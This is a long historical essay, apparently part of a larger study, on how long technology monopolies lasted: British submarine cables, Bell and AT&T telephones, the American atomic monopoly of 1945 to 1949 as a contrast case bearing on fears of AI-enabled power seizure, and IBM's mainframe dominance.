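Britain's control of the routes lasted longer than its technical lead. Germany could make and lay its own cables by 1901, but Britain benefited most from its control of the routes between 1914 and 1918. Landing rights lasted even longer. In the late 1920s RCA had the right to build a radio station in China but could not start building because the British, Danes and Japanese objected.

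Reddy argues that Britain's leverage weakened as rivals built other routes and governments saw the danger of relying on a foreign hub. On this view, a country that uses a chokepoint as a weapon loses it sooner, and people now say the same about American export controls on chips. The cable history gives this some support. By 1906, after the Boer War had shown what Britain could do with its control of the cables, Germany had started its giant radio station near Berlin, partly to reach its West African colonies. France's radio programme after 1918 was explicitly meant to bypass British cables.

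The dates also count against the idea that Britain lost control of the network because of its censorship. American companies were competing on the Atlantic in the 1880s, well before the Boer War, and the British share of the world's cables had already fallen from two-thirds to 56% by 1908. Britain removed a competitor when it cut Germany's cables in 1914, because Germany did not get them back. Shortwave radio, which ruined the cable companies, came from Marconi, a supplier to the British navy, and the British Post Office owned the service that took their customers. Cable rates had been unpopular within the empire for decades. Müller's *Beyond the Means of 99 Percent of the Population* describes a campaign around 1900 for state-owned cables to bring them down. Shortwave would probably have displaced the cables at about the same time even if Britain had not censored telegrams.

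British coercion probably explains why France and Germany spent so much on long-wave radio, and it may have given them an alternative to British cables some years sooner. But Britain could still intercept Germany's radio messages.

It took 50 years for a rival to emerge, from the Channel cable of 1851 to the German-made and German-laid cable of 1901. An equal long-distance service that did not depend on British landing points took about 75 years to arrive, with the shortwave services of 1926 and 1927. British firms lost their majority of the world's cable between 57 and 72 years after 1851. They owned 56% of it in 1908 and 43% in 1923.

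## The telephone: Bell's patents and AT&T's regulated monopoly, 1876 to 1984

The Bell company's position depended almost entirely on American law, whereas British cable companies needed the consent of governments all over the world to land their cables. Patents protected Bell's first monopoly until 1894, after which independent companies took about half of the market. From 1907 Bell built a second monopoly by buying its rivals, and with regulators' approval it dominated American telephones until the Justice Department broke it up in 1984.

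The company that owned Alexander Graham Bell's patents changed its name several times. From 1899 the parent company was American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), and people called the whole group the Bell System.

### The patent monopoly

Bell received his two main patents in March 1876 and January 1877, each for a term of 17 years. His backers in Boston began leasing telephones commercially in 1877. The next year Bell gained a capable and much larger rival when Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, entered the business with instruments that Thomas Edison and Elisha Gray had invented.

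Bell sued for infringement and settled with Western Union in November 1879. According to *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997), Western Union agreed to leave the telephone business for seventeen years, transfer its telephone patents to Bell and sell Bell its exchanges, the offices where operators connected subscribers' lines. Bell agreed to stay out of telegraphy and pay Western Union a fifth of its income from renting out telephones.

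A telephone was easy to make once people understood the principle, so small competitors kept appearing and Bell kept suing them. In 1884 a company in Utica, New York, opened an exchange that soon had 300 subscribers and charged less than half Bell's rates. It closed after Bell sued. An Indiana farmer named John Crump bought telephones from Canada for a private line to his tenant's house. Bell's agents confiscated them, even though Bell had no line or exchange near him.

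Local companies paid Bell $14 a year to lease a telephone that cost about $4 to make. Subscribers resented the prices, though some of the increases reflected the higher cost per subscriber of running larger exchanges. An exchange had to be able to connect any two subscribers, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of subscribers. A hundred subscribers make 4,950 pairs and two hundred make 19,900. Bell's managers had expected large exchanges to cost less per subscriber, but by 1881 they had discovered that large exchanges cost more.

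By 1894 Bell had installed only about 240,000 telephones nationwide, at least 85% of them in businesses. According to History of Computer Communications, Theodore Vail, Bell's general manager from 1878 to 1887, wanted the company to be substantial enough by the time its patents ended to withstand the competition that would surely follow. Bell licensed local companies to run the exchanges, but Vail's contracts let only the parent company connect them to other towns. A local company that broke away would have lost its connection to the surrounding Bell exchanges.

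### The independents

The second patent expired on 30 January 1894. Bell still had others, including Emile Berliner's 1891 patent on a transmitter, but they didn't keep competitors out. Mueller counts 98 independent exchanges at the start of 1894 and 2,780 at the start of 1901, slightly more than Bell had by then. Many opened in places Bell had never served. The larger independent companies then moved into Bell's cities and put up a second set of wires.

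Bell operated 89% of the country's 266,000 telephones at the start of 1894 and 50% of 6.1 million at the start of 1908, according to purple motes' *early U.S. telephone competition*, a blog post that draws on AT&T's own statistics. *The Competitive Years* cites an estimate that a little over ten years after the patents expired, Bell had 1,278,000 customers and the independents had more than 2 million, which would put Bell's share lower, at about 39%. The usual statement that Bell had fallen to about half by 1907 is safer, because AT&T had little reason to understate its own share.

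Bell's revenue per telephone fell by about half in the same period, after adjusting for inflation. AT&T denied in its 1909 annual report that competition was responsible. It compared cities where Bell had a competitor with cities where it had none, and showed that prices had fallen and telephones had spread about equally in both. But purple motes points out that every city in that comparison must already have had telephone service in 1894. Much of the competition was over places without service. By 1920 telephones were more common on American farms (39%) than in American households generally (30%), and 86% of farms in Iowa had one.

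Bell had no technical lead in this period. An independent manufacturer, Automatic Electric, developed dial telephones and the automatic switches that replaced operators. According to *Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History*, Bell caught up in switching only in the 1940s.

### Why subscribers wanted one network

Bell refused to connect its lines to its competitors' lines, and the independents mostly refused to connect to Bell. A business that wanted to reach everyone in town had to pay for two telephones. Among cities of more than 5,000 people, the number with two rival systems peaked at 483 in 1904.

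Network effects favoured whichever system was already larger, because a new subscriber could reach more people on it, even if its service was worse.

Western New York provides unusually clear evidence of this. The Federal Telephone Company, an independent firm with the same management across the region, competed with Bell in several cities there. In Buffalo, where Bell had nearly three times as many subscribers, Federal lost customers even though it installed automatic switching, charged less and advertised heavily. In Jamestown, where Federal was larger than Bell, it was gaining customers.

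Vail returned in 1907 as president of AT&T and made this the basis of his strategy, under the slogan "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". By universal service he meant that all subscribers should be able to call one another. He bought some independent companies and offered others a connection to Bell's long-distance lines, but only if they did not compete with Bell. Historians often treat his refusal to connect competitors as Bell's main weapon, but about 95% of calls at the time went less than fifty miles. Long-distance lines probably mattered very little to most households, though they mattered a good deal to businesses.

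Network effects explain why people wanted a single network, but not why one company had to own it. Legislators could have required rival exchanges to connect, so that the customers of either could call everyone. Some states passed such laws, and some courts struck down orders to connect as confiscation of the companies' property. Bell worked to ensure that the network was unified through mergers. It had often charged less than its costs in cities where it had competitors, and it expected to raise prices once they were gone.

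### How governments came to protect the monopoly

By 1913 AT&T was facing antitrust suits, and the postmaster general wanted the government to take over its long-distance lines. On 19 December AT&T's vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, sent the attorney general a letter that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. In it he promised that AT&T would sell the controlling stake in Western Union it had bought in 1909, stop buying independent companies that competed with it, and open its long-distance lines to independent exchanges.

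AT&T gave up very little. Its offer of long-distance connections covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, and independents had to pay a surcharge of ten cents a call. Calls had to travel on Bell's wires wherever Bell had any. Independents' subscribers could call Bell subscribers but could not receive calls from them. Mueller finds no evidence that any sizeable independent accepted these terms.

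The ban on purchases delayed Bell's expansion for a few years. Then the Justice Department began to allow mergers if Bell gave up as many telephones in one place as it gained in another. In effect, Bell and the independents divided the territory between them, and each became a local monopoly.

In 1917 Kentucky held a referendum on exempting telephone companies from its ban on mergers, and 63% voted in favour. The independents wanted to be able to sell their companies. State utility commissions wanted a single company to regulate, and some kept competitors out. In 1912 the Ohio commission refused to let a company set up in the village of New Washington, although the company offered lower prices and had the village government's support.

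Congress completed the change with the Willis-Graham Act of 1921, which allowed competing telephone companies to merge with the consent of the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, the commission approved 271 of 274 requests between then and 1934. Bell's share of the country's telephones rose from 64% in 1921 to 83% in 1939, when it also had 98% of the long-distance wire. The remaining independents were mostly in small towns and no longer competed with Bell for customers.

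Scholars disagree about how much of this to blame on AT&T. The sociologist Claude Fischer, in another article from Broadband Breakfast, attributes the recovery to lobbying and aggressive lawsuits against competitors and their customers. Mises Wire, a free-market institute's publication, argues that the government created the monopoly, starting with the patents. Mueller emphasises that large independents were still in business in 1913 and that governments could have used antitrust law to stop the mergers, but hardly anyone asked them to. The Buffalo and Kentucky cases support him. Still, before voters tired of competition, Bell had spent years making it unattractive by refusing to connect with rivals and pricing below cost.

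The Communications Act of 1934 put interstate service under a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Regulators set prices so that AT&T earned an approved rate of return on its investment. The company gave up the chance of very high profits and in exchange faced almost no competition for the next three decades.

### The 1956 decree and Bell's patents

In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T to separate it from Western Electric, its manufacturing subsidiary, which made over 90% of the country's telephone equipment. Bell's local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, so other manufacturers had few potential customers. The Department of Defense, which relied on AT&T's research subsidiary, Bell Labs, for military work, lobbied against a break-up. The suit ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric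 but had to stay out of every business other than telecommunications. It also had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge to nearly anyone who asked.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used the decree to test whether a dominant firm's patents hold back other inventors. A new patent has to cite the older patents it builds on, so they counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with about 70,000 patents by others, matched by year, technical class and number of earlier citations. The two groups received citations at nearly the same rate from 1949 to 1954. From 1955, by which time AT&T had proposed the free licences, Bell's patents received more.

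Other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more often between 1955 and 1960 than they would have without the decree. The increase was 32% among inventors and firms that were new to patenting and had few patents, and about 6% among the rest. A check of four large companies that already had patent agreements with Bell, and so gained nothing from the decree, found no increase in their citations. The result also held when the economists left out patents that built on the work of IBM, which signed its own consent decree in 1956.

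None of the increase came from the telephone industry, the subject of the lawsuit. Rivals could now make Bell's equipment without paying royalties, but they still could not sell it, because Bell's local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. The version that Watzinger and colleagues published in 2020 reports the same pattern.

Their estimate of $5.7 billion for the value of the extra inventions is an upper limit, since it assumes that nobody would have made them without the decree. They also find that total patenting rose by about 25% in the technical fields where Bell's patents became free. That rise began in 1953, before AT&T had offered the licences, so the decree can't explain all of it.

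The transistor may explain some of the rest. Bell Labs invented it in 1947. In 1952, AT&T was still the technical leader but faced an antitrust suit that could have split it up. That year it began licensing the patents and holding symposia to teach other companies how to use them. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, by Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, finds that use of the transistor by other inventors then increased dramatically, and that both the licences and the teaching contributed. It also finds that a later cut in royalties made no further difference. Other companies needed permission and instruction more than a lower price.

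### Competitors on Bell's network

Bell's monopoly now depended on its right to decide what could connect to its lines, and the courts and the FCC took that right away in stages. Over Bell's objections, a federal appeals court in 1956 allowed customers to use the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that others in the room couldn't overhear. In 1968 the FCC ruled in favour of the Carterfone, a device that connected two-way radios to the telephone network, and customers gradually gained the right to attach equipment from other manufacturers.

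In long distance, a small company called MCI challenged Bell. It sent calls between cities by microwave towers, so it did not need to lay wires across the country, but it still needed Bell's local lines to reach its customers. In 1971 regulators made Bell connect MCI to those lines.

Bell's competitors kept complaining of obstruction, and in 1974 the Justice Department sued again. Bell then had more than 85% of local service, 85% of long distance and 82% of the equipment market, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). The trial started in 1981. The Department of Defense intervened for AT&T, as it had in the 1950s, and this time the White House also pressed for a settlement. William Baxter, the official in charge, refused to drop the case. He believed that a regulated monopoly has a particular incentive to extend its control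 into unregulated markets. In January 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its local companies.

On 1 January 1984 the local companies became seven independent regional firms, which had to give every long-distance company equal access to their customers. AT&T kept long distance, Western Electric and Bell Labs. According to American Heritage, AT&T owned $150 billion in assets the day before the breakup, more than General Motors, Ford, General Electric, IBM, Xerox and Coca-Cola combined.

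The local companies soon bought more of their equipment elsewhere, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patenting in the fields where Bell had been active with patenting in similar fields where it had not, and found an increase of 19% a year after the break-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 31%. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, though its most important inventions did not become rarer. Telecommunications was changing quickly in the 1980s for other reasons, and the comparison may not remove all of their influence. Still, access to Bell's customers did a great deal for rivals in the telephone industry, which the free patents of 1956 had not helped.

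### AT&T's political power

AT&T had more influence over the US government than most firms ever get. It employed about a million people in 1974. The Department of Defense defended it in two antitrust cases, and in the first the attorney general asked AT&T which concessions it could make "with no real injury". The terms of the 1956 settlement closely followed AT&T's own list. This influence probably delayed a break-up by a generation.

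However, AT&T could not refuse a government order. The Post Office took over the telephone system from August 1918 to July 1919. Regulators set AT&T's prices, and the 1956 decree kept it out of the computer industry just as that industry was starting to grow. AT&T carried most of the country's private telephone conversations for over sixty years without gaining any authority over the officials who regulated it. After 1894, it kept each of its advantages only as long as a legislature, commission or court allowed it to, and it lost its local companies when it could no longer persuade the Justice Department to accept a milder settlement.

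Microwave towers helped end the monopoly by making it cheaper to compete in long distance. But MCI could not have reached customers if regulators had not ordered Bell to connect it.

### How long the two monopolies lasted

Western Union was offering a comparable telephone by 1878, two years after Bell's first patent. Bell removed that rival through a lawsuit, and lawful competition began only in 1894, 18 years after the patent. Bell kept its majority of the market for about 31 years, from 1876 to 1907. For the last 13 of those years, it had no patent that could keep others out, and its share was falling.

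The regulated monopoly has no obvious starting date. Sterling, Bernt and Weiss date the end of local competition to about 1921, the year of the Willis-Graham Act. Counting from then, time to rival was 50 years in long distance, until the order to connect MCI. In switching equipment it was zero, because Automatic Electric was already ahead. Time to lost majority was 63 years, until the break-up in 1984, or 77 if the count starts in 1907, when Bell's share stopped falling. Even 63 years is more than twice the 25 years of legal protection for Boulton and Watt's engine, and longer than any single computer or chip company has held a monopoly.

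## Nuclear weapons: the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a contrast case

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb. This monopoly is included here, although nuclear weapons are not a general-purpose technology, because it is the clearest example of one state alone having a militarily decisive technology. It therefore tests whether a state will use a short lead to gain lasting power, which is what people who fear an AI-based seizure of power want to know.

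The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. The monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris. According to Burr (2009), Soviet leaders wanted to keep the test secret and did not know that the United States could detect it. President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

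### How American intelligence misjudged the date

In October 1946 American intelligence analysts predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Their forecasts got worse as they studied the question further. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that on 24 August 1949 the analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest. The Soviet test took place five days later, nearly four years before the most probable date and about ten months before the earliest. The analysts repeated the 1953 date on 20 September, while other American officials were already studying debris from the test.

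The analysts' main mistake was underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up the rich ore outside Soviet territory and restricted exports of the equipment needed to process it. Geological surveys from before the war showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, so the analysts thought the West could restrict the Soviet supply. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining poorer but usable ore in the Urals.

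The analysts also had evidence that should have changed their minds. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that the Soviets could not have that much ore, and kept their forecast.

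They also used the American project as a timetable, although the Soviets had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. Some forecasters did better. British intelligence expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951, and *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* mentions an estimate of four or five years from the first American test, which was right.

### What espionage saved

Stalin had a modest bomb programme from 1943, and his spies kept him well informed about the American one, but he did not act urgently on their reports. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), which summarises the historian David Holloway's research, says the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, suspected the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. After Hiroshima, Stalin told the programme's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to ask for whatever he liked. The CIA estimated in 1950 that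 as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet project, many of them prisoners.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, was the most important of the spies. He worked on uranium separation in New York and then, from August 1944 to June 1946, on the bomb itself at Los Alamos. He gave the Soviets a sketch of the American plutonium bomb with its main dimensions and explained implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium until it detonates. Soviet physicists had been working on their own design, but Yuli Khariton, one of the leading designers, told The Independent that they decided to copy the American bomb first because they knew it would work and relations with the Americans were getting worse.

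In its 1951 report to the US Congress, *Soviet Atomic Espionage*, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs and three other scientists and technicians had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The committee reasoned that the American project would have been about that far ahead if it had known early in the war what the Soviets learned by the end of 1945. The committee did not know about Theodore Hall, a young Los Alamos physicist whose spying became public only in the 1990s.

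Later estimates are close to this. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that Fuchs alone saved the Soviets six months to two years. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) recounts a conversation with Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist on the project, who said the spies had saved one or two years at most, because the Soviets still had to work everything out, build the reactors and make the plutonium themselves. Carnegie Quarterly puts the likely date of a Soviet bomb built without any help from spies at 1951 or 1952.

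A book review published by the CIA goes further and calls the 1949 test the "direct result" of Soviet spying. Former Soviet intelligence officers made similar claims in the 1990s. *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejected those claims on behalf of the physicists. Both groups wanted the credit, but the physicists have the better argument. Even with a blueprint, the Soviet Union still needed uranium, and its scientists later developed the hydrogen bomb largely on their own.

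Two or three more years could still have mattered a great deal, because the American arsenal was growing fast by 1949.

### Few bombs and few bombers

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official count of American nuclear weapons for each year. Some published tables give higher figures, including those in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* and CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The CNDP table also estimates the Soviet total. The official figures are probably the better guide to the American total.

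| Year | US bombs (Department of Energy) | US bombs (CNDP) | Soviet bombs (CNDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 640 | 25 |

In September 1945, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. By official figures, the stockpile reached the minimum in 1949, the year the monopoly ended, and the ideal number in 1952. The early totals overstate the usable arsenal, which in early 1947 probably consisted of parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled.

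At first, only specially modified B-29s could deliver an atomic bomb, and each carried just one. Just 23 were operational at the end of 1946. They could not reach most Soviet cities and return without bases in other countries. The B-36, which could fly between continents, arrived in 1948 but was not fully in service until 1951.

The Soviet Union also had a large army in the middle of Europe, while the United States had cut its forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million by 1947. American planners doubted that atomic bombing would stop Soviet troops from overrunning western Europe. Western governments probably overestimated the Soviet army, which had also shrunk and had many divisions well below full strength, but they based their decisions on those estimates. The question was still under study in May 1949, when *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues,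 1949) assessed for the Joint Chiefs of Staff what an air offensive would achieve.

Very few Americans knew how weak the arsenal was. Senator Brien McMahon, who wrote most of the 1946 law on atomic energy, complained in a 1949 speech that the public could not tell whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reprints part of the speech. George Kennan, the State Department's head of planning, did not know the number either, according to The New York Review of Books. Stalin had a good idea of the number, thanks to Fuchs.

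### Reluctance, and the lack of a plan

Truman did not regard the atomic bomb as an ordinary weapon. In 1948 he refused the military's request to take custody of the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and remarked that they killed women, children and unarmed people. Voters wanted the troops home and had little interest in another war, especially against a recent ally.

Some American officials hoped that the bomb would give them an advantage in negotiations over eastern Europe, but Holloway finds that they never devised a clear strategy for winning concessions with it. Stalin expected threats and decided to show that he would not be intimidated, so his negotiators took a harder line than they might have otherwise. The Americans seem to have gained less from the bomb in negotiations with him than they had expected.

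When the Soviets blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, though these planes could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted until May 1949, and the Western powers beat it by flying in food and coal. The bomb may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the transport planes, but it did not get him to reopen the roads.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States made one official attempt to replace its monopoly with a permanent system of international control. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a weapon, and would inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those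 it had.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, first banning the bomb and destroying existing ones, then setting up controls. Under the American order, the Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors and abandon their own project while the United States still had its bombs. Even after disarmament, only the Americans and their wartime partners would have had experience of building a bomb. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further.

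More tactful diplomacy would probably not have saved international control. Holloway thinks Stalin would have rejected it even if the Americans had told him about the bomb before using the weapon. Stalin saw the American monopoly as the danger, and a Soviet bomb was the obvious way to end it.

### Bertrand Russell and the case for coercion

Some people thought the United States should use its monopoly while it lasted. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to build the bomb before that country could become a threat.

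The philosopher Bertrand Russell was a more surprising advocate, because he was famous for his pacifism in the First World War. He explained his view in a letter, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948* (Russell 1948). As soon as the Soviets rejected the Baruch Plan, he had urged the countries that favoured international control to form an alliance and "threaten Russia with war" unless it joined them and allowed inspection. He acknowledged that compulsory inspection would legally be an act of war.

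Russell worried about what would happen once the Soviets had bombs too. In an October 1947 lecture in Amsterdam, which a newspaper reported under the headline *Europe's Fate in New War*, he predicted that if war came then, Soviet troops would occupy western Europe and American troops would occupy Britain. The Americans would then bomb the Continent, and the Soviets would bomb Britain. He thought that if war was likely anyway, it was better to confront the Soviets before they had bombs, and that a threat might prevent war altogether.

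Scholars still disagree about whether Russell advocated preventive war. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that he publicly supported a form of it. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, replies that he proposed a conditional threat, meant to prevent war. The distinction mattered more to Russell's reputation than to the policy, because the threat would have worked only if Stalin believed it. If he had refused, the West would have had to fight or back down.

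Albert Einstein, who also wanted world government, disagreed with Russell in 1947 about the roles of the two powers and what to do first, according to Blitz. In November 1950, according to Bone, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn Russell's recent statements as incompatible with his being its president.

Russell's plan also had a practical problem. Stalin already had the troops in 1947 to carry out the occupation of western Europe that Russell predicted, so he could have responded to an American ultimatum by ordering it. The threat would also have relied on an arsenal of thirteen bombs, a number Russell had no way of knowing.

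### Two readings of the American restraint

On one reading, the case suggests that states don't turn even an absolute lead into lasting dominance. In its four years as the only country with the bomb, the United States failed to get the Soviet Union to make concessions in eastern Europe or agree to inspection, and it never seriously tried to get either by force. Its leaders had moral objections to doing so, faced voters who wanted peace, and had no plan for governing a defeated Soviet Union.

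The other reading is that the monopoly was too weak to show what a government would do with a decisive lead. Only the United States had the bomb, but it was far from having a monopoly on military power. For most of the period it had a few dozen bombs at most and few aircraft to carry them, and the Soviet Union was a huge country that could have retaliated by invading western Europe.

The second reading fits the years up to 1948 well, but it fits the years just after the monopoly less well. In 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had about five. Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful they could deliver by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The American advantage was therefore much more usable after 1949 than before. Yet the United States fought the Korean War to a stalemate without using the bomb, and NSC 68, a major strategy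 review of April 1950, recommended a huge military build-up and rejected preventive war. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, writes of the whole Cold War that the Soviets eventually matched each American advance, and that the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it.

So weakness explains a lot of the American restraint at first, and reluctance explains more of it later. But this is a single case, and the leader was an elected government that had just finished a world war. Stalin might have behaved differently with a four-year monopoly.

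The monopoly probably had some effect while it lasted. Burr writes that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade the South, which suggests he had been more cautious without it.

The United States had most of the world's nuclear warheads until the late 1970s, more than thirty years after Hiroshima. But its monopoly lasted only four years, from August 1945 to August 1949, and would probably have lasted six or seven without Soviet spying.

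## Mainframe computers: IBM's dominance, 1952 to 1993

IBM always had competitors in computers, whereas the United States was briefly the only country with the atomic bomb. In the 1960s IBM faced seven smaller American competitors and still took most of the money customers spent on mainframes, the large central computers that served a whole company or government office. In the 1980s it lost control of the industry to companies that supplied or copied its personal computer, but it kept the mainframe business throughout.

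### How IBM won its customers

Before computers, large offices kept records as patterns of holes in cards, which machines sorted and counted. IBM had about 90% of the market for office machinery in 1950, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*.

IBM's old rival Remington Rand beat it to market with a computer, the UNIVAC, in 1951. *IBM in the Computer Era* puts this more than a year ahead of IBM's first computer, but Remington Rand installed fewer than fifty UNIVACs. IBM caught up within a few years because it already had the customers, who kept their records on IBM punched cards and knew IBM's salesmen.

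IBM also rented out its machines, and the rent covered repairs, training and help with programming. Customers liked this because they did not have to pay for a computer all at once. A competitor offering the same terms had to build the machines and then wait years for the rent to cover their cost.

By 1961 IBM had about two-thirds of the American market, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM System/360*. But its various models could not run one another's programs, so customers who outgrew one IBM computer had to rewrite all their programs for the next, and might as well consider a rival's.

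The System/360, which IBM announced in 1964, removed that weakness. It was a family of small and large computers that all ran the same programs, and the smallest could also imitate the 1401, IBM's popular older machine. *The Ancient History of System/360*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that IBM invested about $5 billion in it and that an executive told Fortune magazine the project should be called "you bet your company". *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) reports that all the managers of IBM's existing computer lines opposed it.

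Customers could now start with a small computer and move to a larger one without losing the programs they had paid for. But those programs would not run on a competitor's computer, so leaving IBM was expensive, and it became more expensive as customers wrote more programs.

### What the market shares measure

Estimates of IBM's share differ mainly because they count different things. *System Error* (Levy and Welzer, 1985) gives its share of the American data-processing revenue of the hundred largest firms, a total that includes small computers, attached equipment and services. Other figures cover only mainframes, or all computers at a time when nearly all of them were mainframes. The figure of about 70% is the Justice Department's estimate for its lawsuit, as reported in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (Wu, 2020).

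| Year | Share of all data-processing revenue | Share of mainframes |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 52% | about two-thirds |
| 1968 | 50% | about 70% (1960s, government estimate) |
| 1972 | 37% | |
| 1979 | 31% | |
| 1981 | | 69.4% |
| 1983 | about 36% | 73.8% |

IBM's dominance declines from the late 1960s in the first column, but in the second it is about as great in 1983 as it was twenty years earlier.

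### The 1956 decree

The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1952, when its monopoly was still in punched-card machines. IBM settled in January 1956, the same month as AT&T. The court's decree in *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956) required IBM to offer its machines for sale as well as rent, at prices that did not favour renting, and to license its patents to anyone who asked. IBM could no longer make customers buy its cards. After seven years, it would also have to give up any card-making capacity above half the national total, unless the court found enough competition in cards.

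The decree was meant to cut IBM's share, according to Reason's *IBM* (1974), an article critical of the government. If so, it failed in computers, where IBM's share was about two-thirds five years later. It did let other companies buy IBM machines and rent them out more cheaply. By the late 1960s the Justice Department was accusing IBM of using discounts to hurt these leasing companies.

### Plug-compatible rivals

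All System/360 computers connected to tape drives and other equipment in the same way, so a competitor could sell one drive design to all of IBM's customers. Such equipment was called plug-compatible. *IBM fighting the Plug-Compatible Manufacturers*, a page on the personal website ebbemunk.dk, says that rival tape drives performed as well as IBM's and cost 25% to 50% less. An internal IBM report from February 1970 said that competitors had little difficulty matching the technology, and forecast that they would have 22% of the tape-drive market by 1973.

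Competitors then copied the computer itself. Gene Amdahl, one of the System/360's chief designers, left IBM and in 1975 began selling a mainframe that ran IBM's software. Customers could now switch from IBM's hardware without rewriting any programs.

Levy and Welzer say IBM's share of mainframes fell during the 1970s as compatible machines from other companies appeared, but the table shows it was rising again by the early 1980s. The makers of these machines also depended on IBM, which decided what the next generation of mainframes would have to be compatible with.

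### Software and the lawsuit

IBM had always included software in the price of its computers, which left little room for companies that wanted to sell programs. In the late 1960s, while the Justice Department was preparing another suit, IBM's general counsel, Burke Marshall, advised that the company would lose if it had to defend this practice. IBM's chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., decided in late 1968 to price software separately. On 23 June 1969 the company offered seventeen programs for lease on their own.

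The government had sued anyway, on 17 January 1969. The case dragged on for almost thirteen years and kept growing, according to Stapp's critical account, *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020). The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995) summarises the accusations that IBM had given away software to protect its share, sold certain computers at very low profit to keep customers from buying a competitor's, and announced products that it knew it probably could not deliver on time. The Department wanted to break the company up.

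The trial began in 1975 and produced more than 104,000 pages of transcript. On 8 January 1982, the day he announced the AT&T settlement, William Baxter dropped the case as "without merit". He said that IBM had won its large market share legally and that the evidence of unlawful acts to keep it was very weak, though he did not deny that IBM might have a monopoly. By then IBM had already lost some of its dominance of the industry, according to a news report from the time, *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position*.

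### The Soviet copies

The Soviet Union and its allies copied the System/360 in a family of computers called Ryad, Russian for "series". In a 1966 planning report, a Moscow institute cited the IBM range as a good example, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. The decision to copy it may have been older. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, says that a senior Soviet official leaked the decision about ten years before the article appeared. The official history starts with an agreement between the bloc's governments in December 1969.

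Soviet planners hoped to save time and money by copying IBM's System/360, but the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* found the project at least three years behind schedule and still several years from large-scale production. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) describes the resulting machines as in effect reverse-engineered from the System/360, and backward by Western and Japanese standards. A late-1970s assessment held by the National Security Archive put Soviet computing roughly ten years behind.

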